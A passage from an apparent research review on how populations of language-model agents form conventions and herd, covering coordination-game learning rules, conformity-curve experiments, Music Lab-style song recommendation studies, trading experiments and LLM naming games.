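| −1 | 3, 2, 0 | 0% and 100% | s = 1 |
| 0 | 4, 3, 1 | 7% and 98% | s ≈ 2.8 |
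| +1 | 5, 4, 2 | 91% | s ≈ 4.2 |
| +10 | 14, 13, 11 | 54% | s ≈ 16.6 |

Adding 10 makes the relative differences so small that agents barely distinguish between the payoffs, and the population ends up a little above an even split.

In the first row of the table, a mismatch has a payoff of zero, which breaks the theorem's assumption that payoffs are positive. Both uniform populations are then stable for any s above 1, with a tipping point at about 35% A when s = 3. Rare strategies are no longer protected because a rare format has almost no payoff. If p is the share of A, its payoff is 3p, so its growth rate per existing user contains the factor p^(a − 1) × p^b. As p shrinks, p^(a − 1) grows and p^b shrinks. Their product shrinks if a + b is above 1, which is the same condition as s above 1. A format can therefore die out for good unless it works at least a little when nobody else uses it.

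For real agents, the fraction of jobs completed would be a payoff with a meaningful zero, since zero means that every job failed. A quality rating from 1 to 5 has no meaningful zero, and relabelling the scale as 0 to 4 changes the number of stable states the rule predicts. Even with a good measure, the agents might respond to something else, such as how much better one option is than the other.

### Rules that use payoff differences

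The logit rule is the standard model of agents who respond to differences. An agent that reconsiders chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to e^(βv), where β measures how sharply it responds to payoffs. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at a very high β it nearly always takes the better-paid option. The resting states of the two rules look much alike:

Attractiveness rule: ln(p1/p2) = s(ln v1 − ln v2)

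Logit rule: ln(p1/p2) = β(v1 − v2)

A constant added to both payoffs cancels in the second line but not in the first. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) gives a short proof of a more general result. Under any rule based on payoff differences, adding one constant to everyone's payoff against users of A, and another to everyone's payoff against users of B, does not change how the population moves.

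More than one mixture can also be stable under other rules. Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024), in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*, proved that a coordination game with two strategies has one resting state when β is low and three when it is high enough. In the format game, this threshold is β ≈ 1.38, and adding 10 to every payoff doesn't change it. The agents in this model ignore popularity and don't copy anyone. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, whose rule combines popularity with payoff differences, also found that a coordination game can have two stable mixtures when the popularity exponent is below 1. So multiple stable mixtures don't require payoffs with a meaningful zero, although the attractiveness rule's shares and thresholds do depend on one.

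The rules differ in which games can have several stable states. According to Gavin and colleagues, only coordination games can under logit, and a prisoner's dilemma has a single resting state at every β. Under the attractiveness rule, a prisoner's dilemma can have two stable mixtures. Suppose two players who help each other earn 10 each, two who don't help earn 1 each, and when only one helps, the helper earns 0.1 and the other 11. A player always earns more by not helping. Yet at s = 3 the population can rest with about 0.1% helpers or with about 32%, with a tipping point at 3.5%. Helpers earn about a ninth as much as non-helpers in the first state and nearly four fifths as much in the second. The absolute difference barely changes, from 0.90 to 0.93, so if agents responded to the difference instead of the ratio, the two states would not both be stable.

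They also disagree about how to get a population out of a bad state. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) studies a population locked into a wasteful technology under a rule with the same resting states as logit. The paper proves that the population has three resting states when agents respond sharply to payoffs, with the outer two stable, and one when they respond weakly. It proposes a temporary tax that takes the same fraction of everyone's earnings, whichever technology they use. The tax shrinks the difference in payoffs until the wasteful state disappears. In the paper's illustration, the wasteful technology's share drops from 69% to 15% at that moment. When the tax ends, the population adopts the better technology because it is now past the tipping point.

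Under the attractiveness rule this tax would have no effect, because taking the same fraction from both payoffs leaves their ratio unchanged. A flat bonus would work. If every agent in the format game received an extra 1 per meeting, whatever format it used, a population stuck at 7% A would move to 91%, then continue to 98% once the bonus stopped. Under logit, the bonus would have no effect. Choosing between the tax and the bonus requires knowing how the agents respond to payoffs, which can't be inferred from the existence of two stable states.

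### Two populations with different sensitivities

So far every agent has had the same sensitivity, but agents from different developers or with different roles may differ. Płatkowski and Zakrzewski study two populations in which agents interact only with members of the other population, as agents that send jobs and agents that receive them might. Each agent looks at what is popular in its own population, but its payoff depends on what the other population does.

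If a mismatch gives no payoff, only one mixture can be at rest, apart from a borderline case. It is stable when the product of the two sensitivities, s1 × s2, is below 1 and unstable when the product is above 1, in which case both populations move toward the same uniform format. The product matters because each population responds to the other. If the ratio of A to B among the senders rises by 1%, the ratio at which the receivers would rest rises by s2%, and the senders' own ratio then rises by s1 × s2%. The disturbance therefore grows if s1 × s2 is greater than 1.

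Suppose the senders have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the receivers 3. If everyone had a sensitivity of 0.5, the population would settle into a stable mixture of the two formats. But the product of the two sensitivities is 1.5, so the senders end up in a convention because of the receivers. If the senders' sensitivity were 0.25, the product would be 0.75, and the senders would keep the receivers in a mixture instead. Measuring the sensitivity of one developer's agents therefore isn't enough to tell whether those agents could get locked in.

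When mismatches pay something, the product has to be higher. In another of the paper's examples, senders earn 3 when both sides use A and 2 when both use B, receivers earn 2 and 3, and a mismatch pays each side 1. Here a product below about 5.7 always gives a single mixture, so sensitivities of 1 and 3 would not be enough for two. With a sensitivity of 3 on both sides, there are two stable states:

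| State | Senders using A | Receivers using A | Senders' average payoff | Receivers' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly A | 92% | 82% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Mostly B | 18% | 8% | 1.8 | 2.5 |

An unstable state lies between the two conventions, with about 59% of senders and 41% of receivers on A. Senders and receivers prefer different conventions, so neither convention is one that everyone would like to undo, as "everyone uses B" was in the original format game. Which convention the population settles on depends on its history.

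Temporarily changing how randomly one learner chooses can move both learners to a different stable state. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) gives an example with two learners who respond to payoffs with different amounts of randomness. Both earn something only when they match, with rewards of 10 or 5 for the first and 2 or 4 for the second. They start in a stable but inefficient equilibrium. The first learner's randomness increases until only one equilibrium remains, then returns to its original level, while the second learner's stays fixed throughout. The pair ends up in a different state.

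## How strongly language models follow displayed popularity

The most direct way to measure how strongly language models follow one another is to give an agent a list of the others' current choices and record what it picks.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, did this with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most pairs were political or social, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels, and a few were trivial, such as pizza against pasta. In the main experiments, 50 agents ran on the same model and each held one of the two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent received a shuffled list of all the other agents' current opinions, under random names, and had to reply with the opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps. The prompt left out its current opinion,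 gave no arguments for either side and offered no reward for agreeing. Where a model had a thinking mode, the researchers turned it off or set it to its lowest level.

### The response curve

Let m be the majority's margin, meaning the share of agents on A minus the share on B. It is 0 at an even split, 0.4 when 70% support A, and −1 when everyone supports B. For almost all models and pairs, the chance that an agent picks A closely follows

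P(m) = ½[1 + tanh k(m + h)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The conformity strength, k, sets how steeply the agent's choice follows the majority. At k = 0 it picks at random. The built-in bias, h, is the agent's preference for A apart from the majority's pull. An agent is equally likely to pick either opinion when m = −h, so with h = 0.1 it takes a slight majority for B, 55% to 45%, to cancel the preference for A.

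With k = 2 and h = 0.1, the curve gives these values:

| Displayed share of A | Chance that an agent picks A |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 77% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 98.7% | 98.7% |

A gains supporters whenever the second number is larger than the first. At 20% A loses ground, and at 50% it gains.

### The condition for two stable states

In a large population, the margin changes at a rate proportional to tanh k(m + h) − m, so it is at rest when

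m = tanh k(m + h)

A resting state is stable if the curve on the right is less steep there than the line m on the left. A small rise in the margin then produces a smaller rise in the margin among new choices, and the population returns to the resting state. The slope of the curve at a resting state is k(1 − m²), so the state is stable when k(1 − m²) is below 1.

There is one resting state if k is at most 1, because the curve is then never steeper than the line. If k is above 1, the curve is steeper than the line near its middle, and there can be three. With k = 2 and h = 0.1, the resting margins are about 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93, which correspond to 98.7%, 40% and 3.5% of the population choosing A. The slopes there are about 0.1, 1.9 and 0.3, so the outer two states are stable and the middle one is the tipping point.

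A strong enough bias removes the state in which most agents support the disfavoured opinion. As h grows, that state and the tipping point move together, and they merge when k(1 − m²) = 1. Solving this along with the resting condition gives the largest bias that still allows two stable states:

h_max = √(1 − 1/k) − (1/k) artanh √(1 − 1/k)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The last column below translates this limit into what an agent does when the others are evenly split.

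| k | Largest bias that allows two stable states | Chance of picking the favoured opinion at an even split, with that bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 99.8% |

At k = 3, agents that pick A nine times out of ten when the others are evenly divided can still get stuck with a large majority for B. A test that shows a model a balanced group, or no group, could therefore miss the state where most agents pick B.

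### What the populations did

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the two-state region for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. The share was about 60% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to have a lower k and fewer pairs in the region.

These percentages come from fitted curves, so De Marzo and colleagues also simulated whole populations of agents. In one simulation, agents chose between classifying people by gender self-identification and by biological sex. From an even split, Gemma 3 27B agents always moved to self-identification. When 70% of them started on biological sex, some runs ended near unanimity on one side and some on the other. When 90% started there, virtually all runs ended near unanimity on biological sex. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model ended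 up on renewable energy from every starting point. Llama 3.1 8B showed no second stable state, even on the gender and sex question.

The researchers then picked 20 pairs at random for each model and ran each pair ten times, starting with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The population tended to stay on that side where the curve predicted two stable states, and returned to the favoured side elsewhere. This is good evidence for the theory because it tests whether a curve fitted to single choices can predict how populations behave.

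They also tested for hysteresis by adding agents that never changed their opinion. They varied the number of these agents step by step, going from strong pressure for B to no pressure, then to strong pressure for A, and back. For the gender pair, the population kept its existing majority well after the pressure had changed direction, then switched abruptly. Across models and pairs, the switching points were close to those calculated from k and h.

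The loop alone is not conclusive because the population made only 50 updates at each new level before measurement began. If each update involved one agent, as in the paper's other simulations, the average agent had reconsidered about once, and even a population with a single stable state could have lagged behind the changing pressure. The researchers avoided this problem in a simpler test, where they added fixed agents and then removed them. The population stayed on its new side for the gender pair but went back for the energy pair, although the fixed agents in the energy test had outnumbered the others by more than four to one.

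In the paper, collective misalignment means that a population settles on the opposite side from the one it reaches from an even start. This definition is narrower than the name suggests. A population stuck on pasta would count if it reached the other option from an even start, and people may want to change some of the models' built-in preferences.

### How general the curve is

The curve kept its shape at three levels of randomness in the models' output, with five wordings of the prompt, and in groups of 20 to 500. But k and h shifted somewhat with the wording, enough that a pair could have two stable states under one prompt and only one under another. The percentages above therefore depend on both the model and the prompt.

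In larger groups k stayed level or rose a little and the bias shrank, so lock-in became, if anything, slightly more likely. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) tested earlier models in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, first published in 2024, and found that k fell as the group grew for most of them. They measured the curve for equivalent options, so there was no h to fit. Groups of 50 agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while those on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the curve and sometimes went against small majorities.

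Questions of fact give similar results. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) tested beliefs about temperature and the next day's commuting time. With both a Qwen model and Mistral 7B, individual adoption followed an S-shaped curve, populations ended in one of two camps, and consensus showed hysteresis. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) fitted a logistic curve, which is equivalent to the tanh curve. It added a term for the agent's own current position and found that each message had less influence as an agent received more of them. The resulting equations can also have two stable states with a tipping point between them.

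### Conformity strength and the popularity exponent

The measured curve and the attractiveness rule, u = p^a × v^b, come from separate literatures, and the comparison that follows is an inference from the two equations. It is easiest to make with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B:

Measured curve: 2k(m + h)

Attractiveness rule: a ln(p1/p2) + b ln(v1/v2)

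Near an even split, ln(p1/p2) is approximately 2m, so k corresponds to the popularity exponent a, and 2kh to the payoff term. With k = 2, h = 0.1 and b = 1, the built-in bias has the same effect as a payoff about 49% higher.

A k above 1 therefore corresponds to conformist copying, which is outside the range of Płatkowski and Zakrzewski's model, so their theorem about one or three resting mixtures doesn't cover these agents and the experiments don't test it. Two stable states arise here even though agents get no payoff from matching, as they did under the attractiveness rule with a = 2 and b = 0.

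The two rules part ways when one option is rare:

| Displayed share | Chance of adoption, a = 2, equal payoffs | Chance of adoption, k = 2, no bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 16% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 83% |

According to the measured curve, agents sometimes pick an option that no other agent supports. The stable states are therefore just short of unanimity, and neither opinion disappears permanently.

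The measured curve also matches the logit rule exactly. Under that rule, the log-odds are β times the difference in payoffs, which in the format game is 5p − 2, or 2.5(m + 0.2). A logit agent playing that game would therefore produce the measured curve with k = 1.25β and h = 0.2, even though it doesn't respond to popularity as such. We therefore can't tell from the curve's shape why an agent follows the majority. The format game's threshold of β ≈ 1.38 corresponds to k ≈ 1.73, where the largest bias that allows two stable states is 0.2, the same as the game's h.

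### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

Showing an agent only a list of names and opinions may exaggerate how strongly it follows popularity, because it has little else to go on. Another kind of experiment, modeled on the Music Lab, gives agents something to judge. In the Music Lab, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to unknown songs and download those they liked. They divided participants among separate worlds with the same 48 songs. In some worlds, people saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song, and in others they did not. Seeing the counts made success more unequal and less predictable. The best songs seldom failed and the worst seldom succeeded, but any other result was possible.

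*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design for 13 models. The researchers generated 48 new songs, so no model could know them from its training, and showed the agents titles and lyrics without sound. Each agent had an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. It chose four titles, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each song. Each recommendation added one to that song's count, which the next agent saw.

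Each model had 17 worlds. In one, 1,440 agents saw no counts. In eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw counts beside titles listed in random order. In eight "strong influence" worlds of the same size, agents saw the counts with the titles sorted by count.

The paper has three main measures:

- Divergence from independent choice compares the songs' shares of recommendations in a world with their shares where agents saw no counts. For each song, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two shares, weight it by the song's share in the influenced world, and add up the results. (This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) It is 0 if the shares are identical. With two songs at 50% each under independent choice and 90% and 10% under influence, it is about 0.37.
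- Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds run under the same conditions, over all pairs of worlds and all songs.
- Self-correction compares the two halves of a world's history. It is positive if the ranking of songs in the second half's recommendations is closer to the independent ranking than the first half's was.

Popularity counts changed every model's choices. On average, the models diverged about nine times as much as the people in the Music Lab under weak influence and four times as much under strong influence. Models that don't reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as much as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as much under strong influence. The non-reasoning models were also more than twice as unpredictable as people, while the reasoning models were modestly more unpredictable. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash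 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

The next table shows how well a song's share among the first 30 agents in the same world and its share under independent choice each predicted its success. The numbers are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. In the first column of each pair, the later shares exclude the first 30 agents.

| Group | First 30, weak influence | Independent choice, weak influence | First 30, strong influence | Independent choice, strong influence |
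|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Non-reasoning models, average | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, almost everything depended on the first 30 agents.

In 15 of 16 worlds, people's choices moved closer to the independent ranking in the second half. The models showed no consistent change, and under strong influence their average change was close to zero. Reasoning models did not reliably move closer to the ranking either, although their choices had deviated less from it to begin with.

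Hashemi and colleagues treat the comparison with people as a rough benchmark. People heard recordings, chose how many to sample, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. In the weak-influence experiment, they also saw the songs in a grid instead of a list. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap between people and models. Comparisons between models are safer because every model had the same task. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced divergence and unpredictability, but the main patterns remained. No world mixed different models, and agents did not converse or receive rewards for being right.

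### Different histories, one stable state

Worlds can end up different even if none has a stable state, meaning one it would tend to return to after a disturbance. For example, suppose an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red settles down in every run, at a value equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. That value depends entirely on the history of draws, but it isn't stable, because if someone adds a batch of red balls, the share doesn't tend to return to where it was.

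Worlds can also differ because they are all moving slowly towards the same state. Recommendation counts never go down, so early choices stay on display while each new one changes the shares less. Suppose a song has a single stable share and, near it, a rise of 10 percentage points in the song's share of past recommendations raises its share of new ones by 9 points. The gap between the song's current share and its stable share is then proportional to the number of recommendations raised to the power −0.1. Between the 30th agent and the 720th, the number of recommendations grows about 24-fold, and 73% of the gap remains.

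In the Music Lab experiment reported in *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the displayed popularity of songs for 12,207 participants, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. But Hashemi and colleagues note that songs with high appeal eventually recovered, and they do not claim that the models' worlds would never correct themselves in a longer run.

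The opinion experiments are better evidence for several stable states. Their agents saw only current opinions, which could reverse. The researchers also started populations on both sides and checked whether they returned after a disturbance.

### Models that herd less than people

In financial experiments, models have sometimes followed others too little. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee used language models to repeat a trading experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals. Traders could buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each saw the earlier trades and a private signal that was correct 70% of the time. Herding meant trading with the majority regardless of one's own signal. Hansen and Lee averaged the results of four models, two from Anthropic and one each from Meta and Amazon.

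In one version the price fully reflected earlier trades, so following one's own signal was always best. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. The models never herded, and the professionals herded in about 5% of decisions. In the other version the price adjusted too slowly, which sometimes made herding profitable:

| Traders | Followed own signal | Herded | Herding would have paid |
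|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 51% | 6% | 40% |
| Models | 97% | 0% | 37% |
| Models told when herding pays | 19% | 47% | 82% |

The models' independence here was partly a mistake. In one round, the history showed four purchases and one sale, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only the signal to value the asset, at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. With the earlier trades included, the values were 96 and 83, so buying was right in either case. The model ignored those trades even with its extended thinking mode on.

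These results are compatible with the opinion experiments. In a market, buying by others raises the price, which makes following them less attractive, but choosing a popular opinion or file format has no such effect. The trading agents also had a signal of known accuracy and a formula for turning it into a decision. It is unclear how they would behave in a crisis, since *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* notes that nobody has yet tested whether herding rises under stress.

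A trading simulation comes closer to the copying of strategies. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 32 agents one of two trading styles, based either on price patterns or on companies' accounts. Every ten trading days, each agent saw its own returns, the other style's average profit and the number of agents using each style, and could switch. Half the agents were told they were inclined to follow the crowd. Among agents running on Qwen 2.5 72B, those told this switched towards more popular styles than the rest did. There was no significant difference with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or DeepSeek.

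This is weaker evidence against copying than it appears. The test measures whether being told to herd makes a difference, so it would also show no effect if all the agents followed the majority equally. The Qwen result is fragile too, because its p-value was 0.04 and, with four models, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck.

### Evidence, reasoning and incentives

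Agents seem to follow the majority most when they have little other information. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in a study reviewed by Hashemi and colleagues, found that models conformed more when they were less certain of their own answer. This is consistent with agents being strongly influenced by a bare list of opinions but only weakly by earlier trades when they also have a clear signal. Agents that can test a file format on their own jobs should therefore follow the majority less than agents that see only how many others use it.

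The evidence on more capable models conflicts. De Marzo and colleagues found that the larger model in each of three families tended to follow the majority more closely, though the difference was pronounced in only one, and they expect the problem to grow. In the song experiment, models with higher scores on a general intelligence index diverged less from independent choice. This may be because a more capable model reads a list of opinions more accurately, which makes its response steeper when it has no other information, but also judges lyrics better when they are available. The models also reasoned to different extents in the two papers, so comparing the results can't separate the effect of capability from that of reasoning.

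Reasoning may help mainly when a model can work out the answer. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), also in that review, compared ways of reducing conformity in 23 models. Most made models less willing to accept their peers' answers, whether correct or wrong. Reasoning made models better at both accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones on questions where they could derive the answer, but the trade-off remained on two other sets of questions. In markets, *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that behaviour varied widely between models, and it cites a report that newer reasoning models tend to value assets at their fundamental price. By late 2026, newer models had replaced those used in all these experiments, so the measured values of k are better read as examples than as current estimates.

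Stated rewards had little effect on the language models that acted as traders in Hansen and Lee's study. The models followed their own signal at least 95% of the time, whether the prompt offered nothing or a million pounds per unit of profit. Telling them when herding was profitable changed their behaviour far more. Signal colours also mattered. The models followed their signal 99% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad, but with the colours reversed they did so only 51% of the time and herded in about 9% of decisions.

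None of these experiments rewarded agents for matching each other, unlike the format game and the naming game used in experiments on conventions. Such a reward could create two stable states where conformity alone would not. Suppose agents in the format game have a conformity strength of 0.8 and no built-in bias, and also respond to payoffs by the logit rule with β = 0.8. Neither effect is strong enough on its own, since the threshold is 1 for conformity strength and about 1.38 for β. If their log-odds simply add up, the combined curve has k = 1.8 and h ≈ 0.11. This bias is below 0.22, the largest that allows two stable states at that strength, so the population could get stuck on the worse format.

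## Conventions that language models form by playing each other

The naming game rewards agents for matching, but an agent learns what is popular only from the partners it happens to meet. The format example works in much the same way if agents learn which formats are in use from the jobs they receive.

### How the game works

The naming game goes back to Luc Steels's 1995 work on how a group could build a shared vocabulary. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical version. Each agent keeps a list of words for the same object. At each step, a random speaker says a word from its list to a random listener, or makes one up if the list is empty. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it to its list. The group ends up with a single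 word without anyone steering it.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the game to language models. In the main version, 24 agents run on the same model and the words are ten letters of the alphabet. Each interaction has the same steps:

1. The simulation picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, the ten letters in a fresh random order, and a record of its own last five games, including both players' choices and the points.
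3. Both agents choose a letter at the same time.
4. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points. Otherwise each loses 50.
5. Each agent adds the result to its memory and drops the oldest one once the memory is full.

The prompt describes a game against a single partner and never mentions a population, so an agent has no reason to aim for a population-wide convention and cannot see one.

With such a short memory, agents can disagree about which letter is ahead. Suppose 70% of agents use M and the other 30% use Q. About 84% of agents have met mostly M users in their last five games, and the other 16% have met mostly Q users. If every agent picks the letter that most of its last five partners used, the share of M rises from 70% to 84%, even though no agent sees which letter the majority uses. Near an even split, this rule has the same effect as a conformity strength of about 1.9 in the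 response to displayed majorities, well above the threshold of 1.

Language models seem to choose roughly by fictitious play. Under this rule, an agent expects its next partner to choose as its recent partners did, and picks the best reply. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) compared the choices of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents with this rule and with reinforcement learning, under which an agent picks the letter that has earned it the most. Both rules predicted the agents' choices far better than chance, but fictitious play fitted better at every memory length. Given 240 of the agents' histories, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini each picked the same letter as Gemini about 95% of the time.

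### Why some letters win more often

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all four formed conventions. All but the oldest, Llama 2, did so within about 15 rounds, where a round is long enough for the average agent to play at least once. Conventions also formed in groups of 200 agents, and when agents had 26 letters to choose from.

All the letters carry the same reward, so each should become the convention equally often, but some did so far more often than others. With the full alphabet, populations always settled on A, which individual agents strongly preferred from the start. More surprisingly, populations of Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents also favoured some letters in a set of ten without A, even though individual agents showed no significant preference among those letters in their first game. The researchers call this collective bias.

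They traced how it arises with two letters, Q and M, and Llama 3.1 70B:

| What the agent remembers | Chance that it picks M |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| Picked M, partner picked M | 99% |
| Picked Q, partner picked Q | 0.3% |
| Picked M, partner picked Q | 0.5% |
| Picked Q, partner picked M | 95% |
| Picked M and met Q, then picked Q and met M | 85% |
| Picked Q and met M, then picked M and met Q | 55% |

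After one game, agents repeat a letter that matched and otherwise switch to their partner's, with little sign of preferring either letter. A preference for M appears after two mismatches. The last two rows describe the same history with the letters swapped, so an agent that treated Q and M alike would pick M 15% of the time in the last row, but the actual figure is 55%. By the third game, the average chance of picking M is 56%, and from then on agents meet M more often, which reinforces the preference.

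So "collective bias without individual bias" is true only in a narrow sense. With two letters and a memory of five games, an agent can have 1,365 different memories, and the test for individual bias covers only the empty one. Testing an agent without any history therefore misses its preference for M, which appears only after certain histories. It takes a population to produce those histories and compound their effect.

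### Do the models already know the game?

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg (2025) objected that the agents might be reproducing a known result from their training data. According to the reply by Flint Ashery and colleagues, Barrie and Törnberg gave a model the prompt and asked whether it recognised the situation. The model's answer identified a coordination game, gave repeating the same move after a match as the best strategy, and predicted rapid convergence. Barrie and Törnberg also thought it trivial that agents eventually agree if they keep using whatever word last succeeded.

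In the reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the model was predicting agreement between two players. They asked several models whether they faced one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. In a population, sticking with the first word that works would prevent agreement, because different pairs first match on different words. The agents also can't learn from training which letter is correct, since all letters earn the same reward, and the favourites differ between models. Finally, agents following a script for convergence should not give up an established convention, but some did when a minority pushed for another letter, and some Llama 3.1 populations did even without such a minority.

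This is convincing about which letter wins, but less so about the rule the agents follow. They could have learned from game theory texts to repeat what worked and otherwise copy their partner, and a minority could overturn a convention among agents that do this. The experiments don't test whether agents would also use the rule in a job that doesn't look like a textbook game, and that matters more for predicting what they will do than where the rule comes from.

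Agents may also agree simply because they all prefer the same name. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with 12 open-weight models small enough for one consumer graphics card. Ten of them formed conventions. Six did so after 50 interactions, the earliest point the test could detect one. Five of these six have full records, and in all five the agents matched from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list.

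Every agent had seen the names in the same order. When each agent got its own order, these five models still converged, but needed 75 to 129 interactions. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents share a preference for certain names, and that they negotiate once the common order is gone. Agreement that comes from a shared preference is closer to a custom than to a convention. List order can't explain the earlier results of Flint Ashery and colleagues, who shuffled the letters for every agent in every game.

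Whether a convention forms can depend on minor details of the prompt, such as its format. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, Phi-3 agents formed a convention in 90% of runs when the prompt described the agent's persona in a sentence, and in none when it gave the same information in a table.

### Large groups always reach the same word

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of population size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ 32B, with 11 pairs of words such as "her" and "his" or "short" and "tall". Because running thousands of language models at once would have cost too much, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. In the cases they checked, the simulations closely matched populations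 of real models.

Interaction could create a preference where an agent had none, or strengthen or reverse an initial one. Llama agents, for example, initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay". The favoured word also depended on the model, with QwQ and Phi-4 populations choosing "her" over "his", and GPT-4o and Llama populations choosing "his".

As groups grew, the favoured word won more often. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs in four groups of increasing size. Above some threshold size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair. (Large Llama populations never agreed on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more".)

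This happens because all agents start with an empty memory. A few chance matches early on can put either word ahead in a small group, but in a large group chance averages out and the population follows nearly the same path every time. The same happens in the format game under the replicator equation, where a large population that starts at 50% A always ends up on A, even though everyone using B is also stable.

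Flint and colleagues calculated whether each word in a pair would be locally stable once everyone used it. By their figures, both words are stable in 32 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair. This includes all 11 pairs for GPT-4o and for Phi-4, but only two for Llama.

One of Llama's two cases is doubtful. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) started populations of 10,000 agents on each word. Llama agents abandoned "short" without any outside pressure, although it should be stable according to the calculation. For the other three models, the disfavoured word usually survived until a substantial minority of agents insisted on the favoured one.

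A large population can therefore have two stable conventions and still look deterministic. Someone who ran it a thousand times from an empty start and got the same word each time could easily conclude that no other outcome was possible. Smaller groups might reveal the second convention, because chance sometimes takes them there. Starting the population in different states is a more direct test.

### Does such a population have a norm of its own?

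Anagnou and Salge argue in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) that a population that always reaches the same word doesn't have a norm. They define a norm as a regularity that members maintain by rewarding or penalising one another, and similar communities must be able to arrive at different ones. Because different runs of the ten-letter game ended on different letters, they accept it as an example, though a weak one. Above the threshold size, they call the result "social scaffolding" because the way the agents interact already determines which word they will reach, even though they still hold one another to it.

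They compare this to high-frequency trading, where firms compete to react a few milliseconds faster than their rivals. Each firm's speed affects the others' profits, but every such market ends up in the same race instead of settling on a slower pace.

The comparison doesn't quite fit the cases with two stable words. If all firms in a market agreed to be slow, the agreement would end as soon as one invested in speed, whereas a population that uses the disfavoured word can keep using it. Anagnou and Salge acknowledge that the disfavoured word may be stable, but don't count it if populations never reach it from similar starting conditions.

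This makes sense for deciding whether a group chose its own norm, but it leaves out the important case for lock-in. Suppose every country had independently ended up driving on the right because most people are right-handed. Drivers would still keep right mainly because others did, and a country that for some reason drove on the left would have trouble changing. Similarly, if an instruction once led agents to use a word they would never have reached by themselves, they could get stuck on it.

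Anagnou and Salge also note that the experimenters rewarded the models for matching. The naming game shows that language models can sustain a convention when rewarded this way, but not which conventions they would form in a job with vaguer aims. A purchasing agent told to "get a good deal", for example, has no score for agreeing with anyone.

### When a small lead grows

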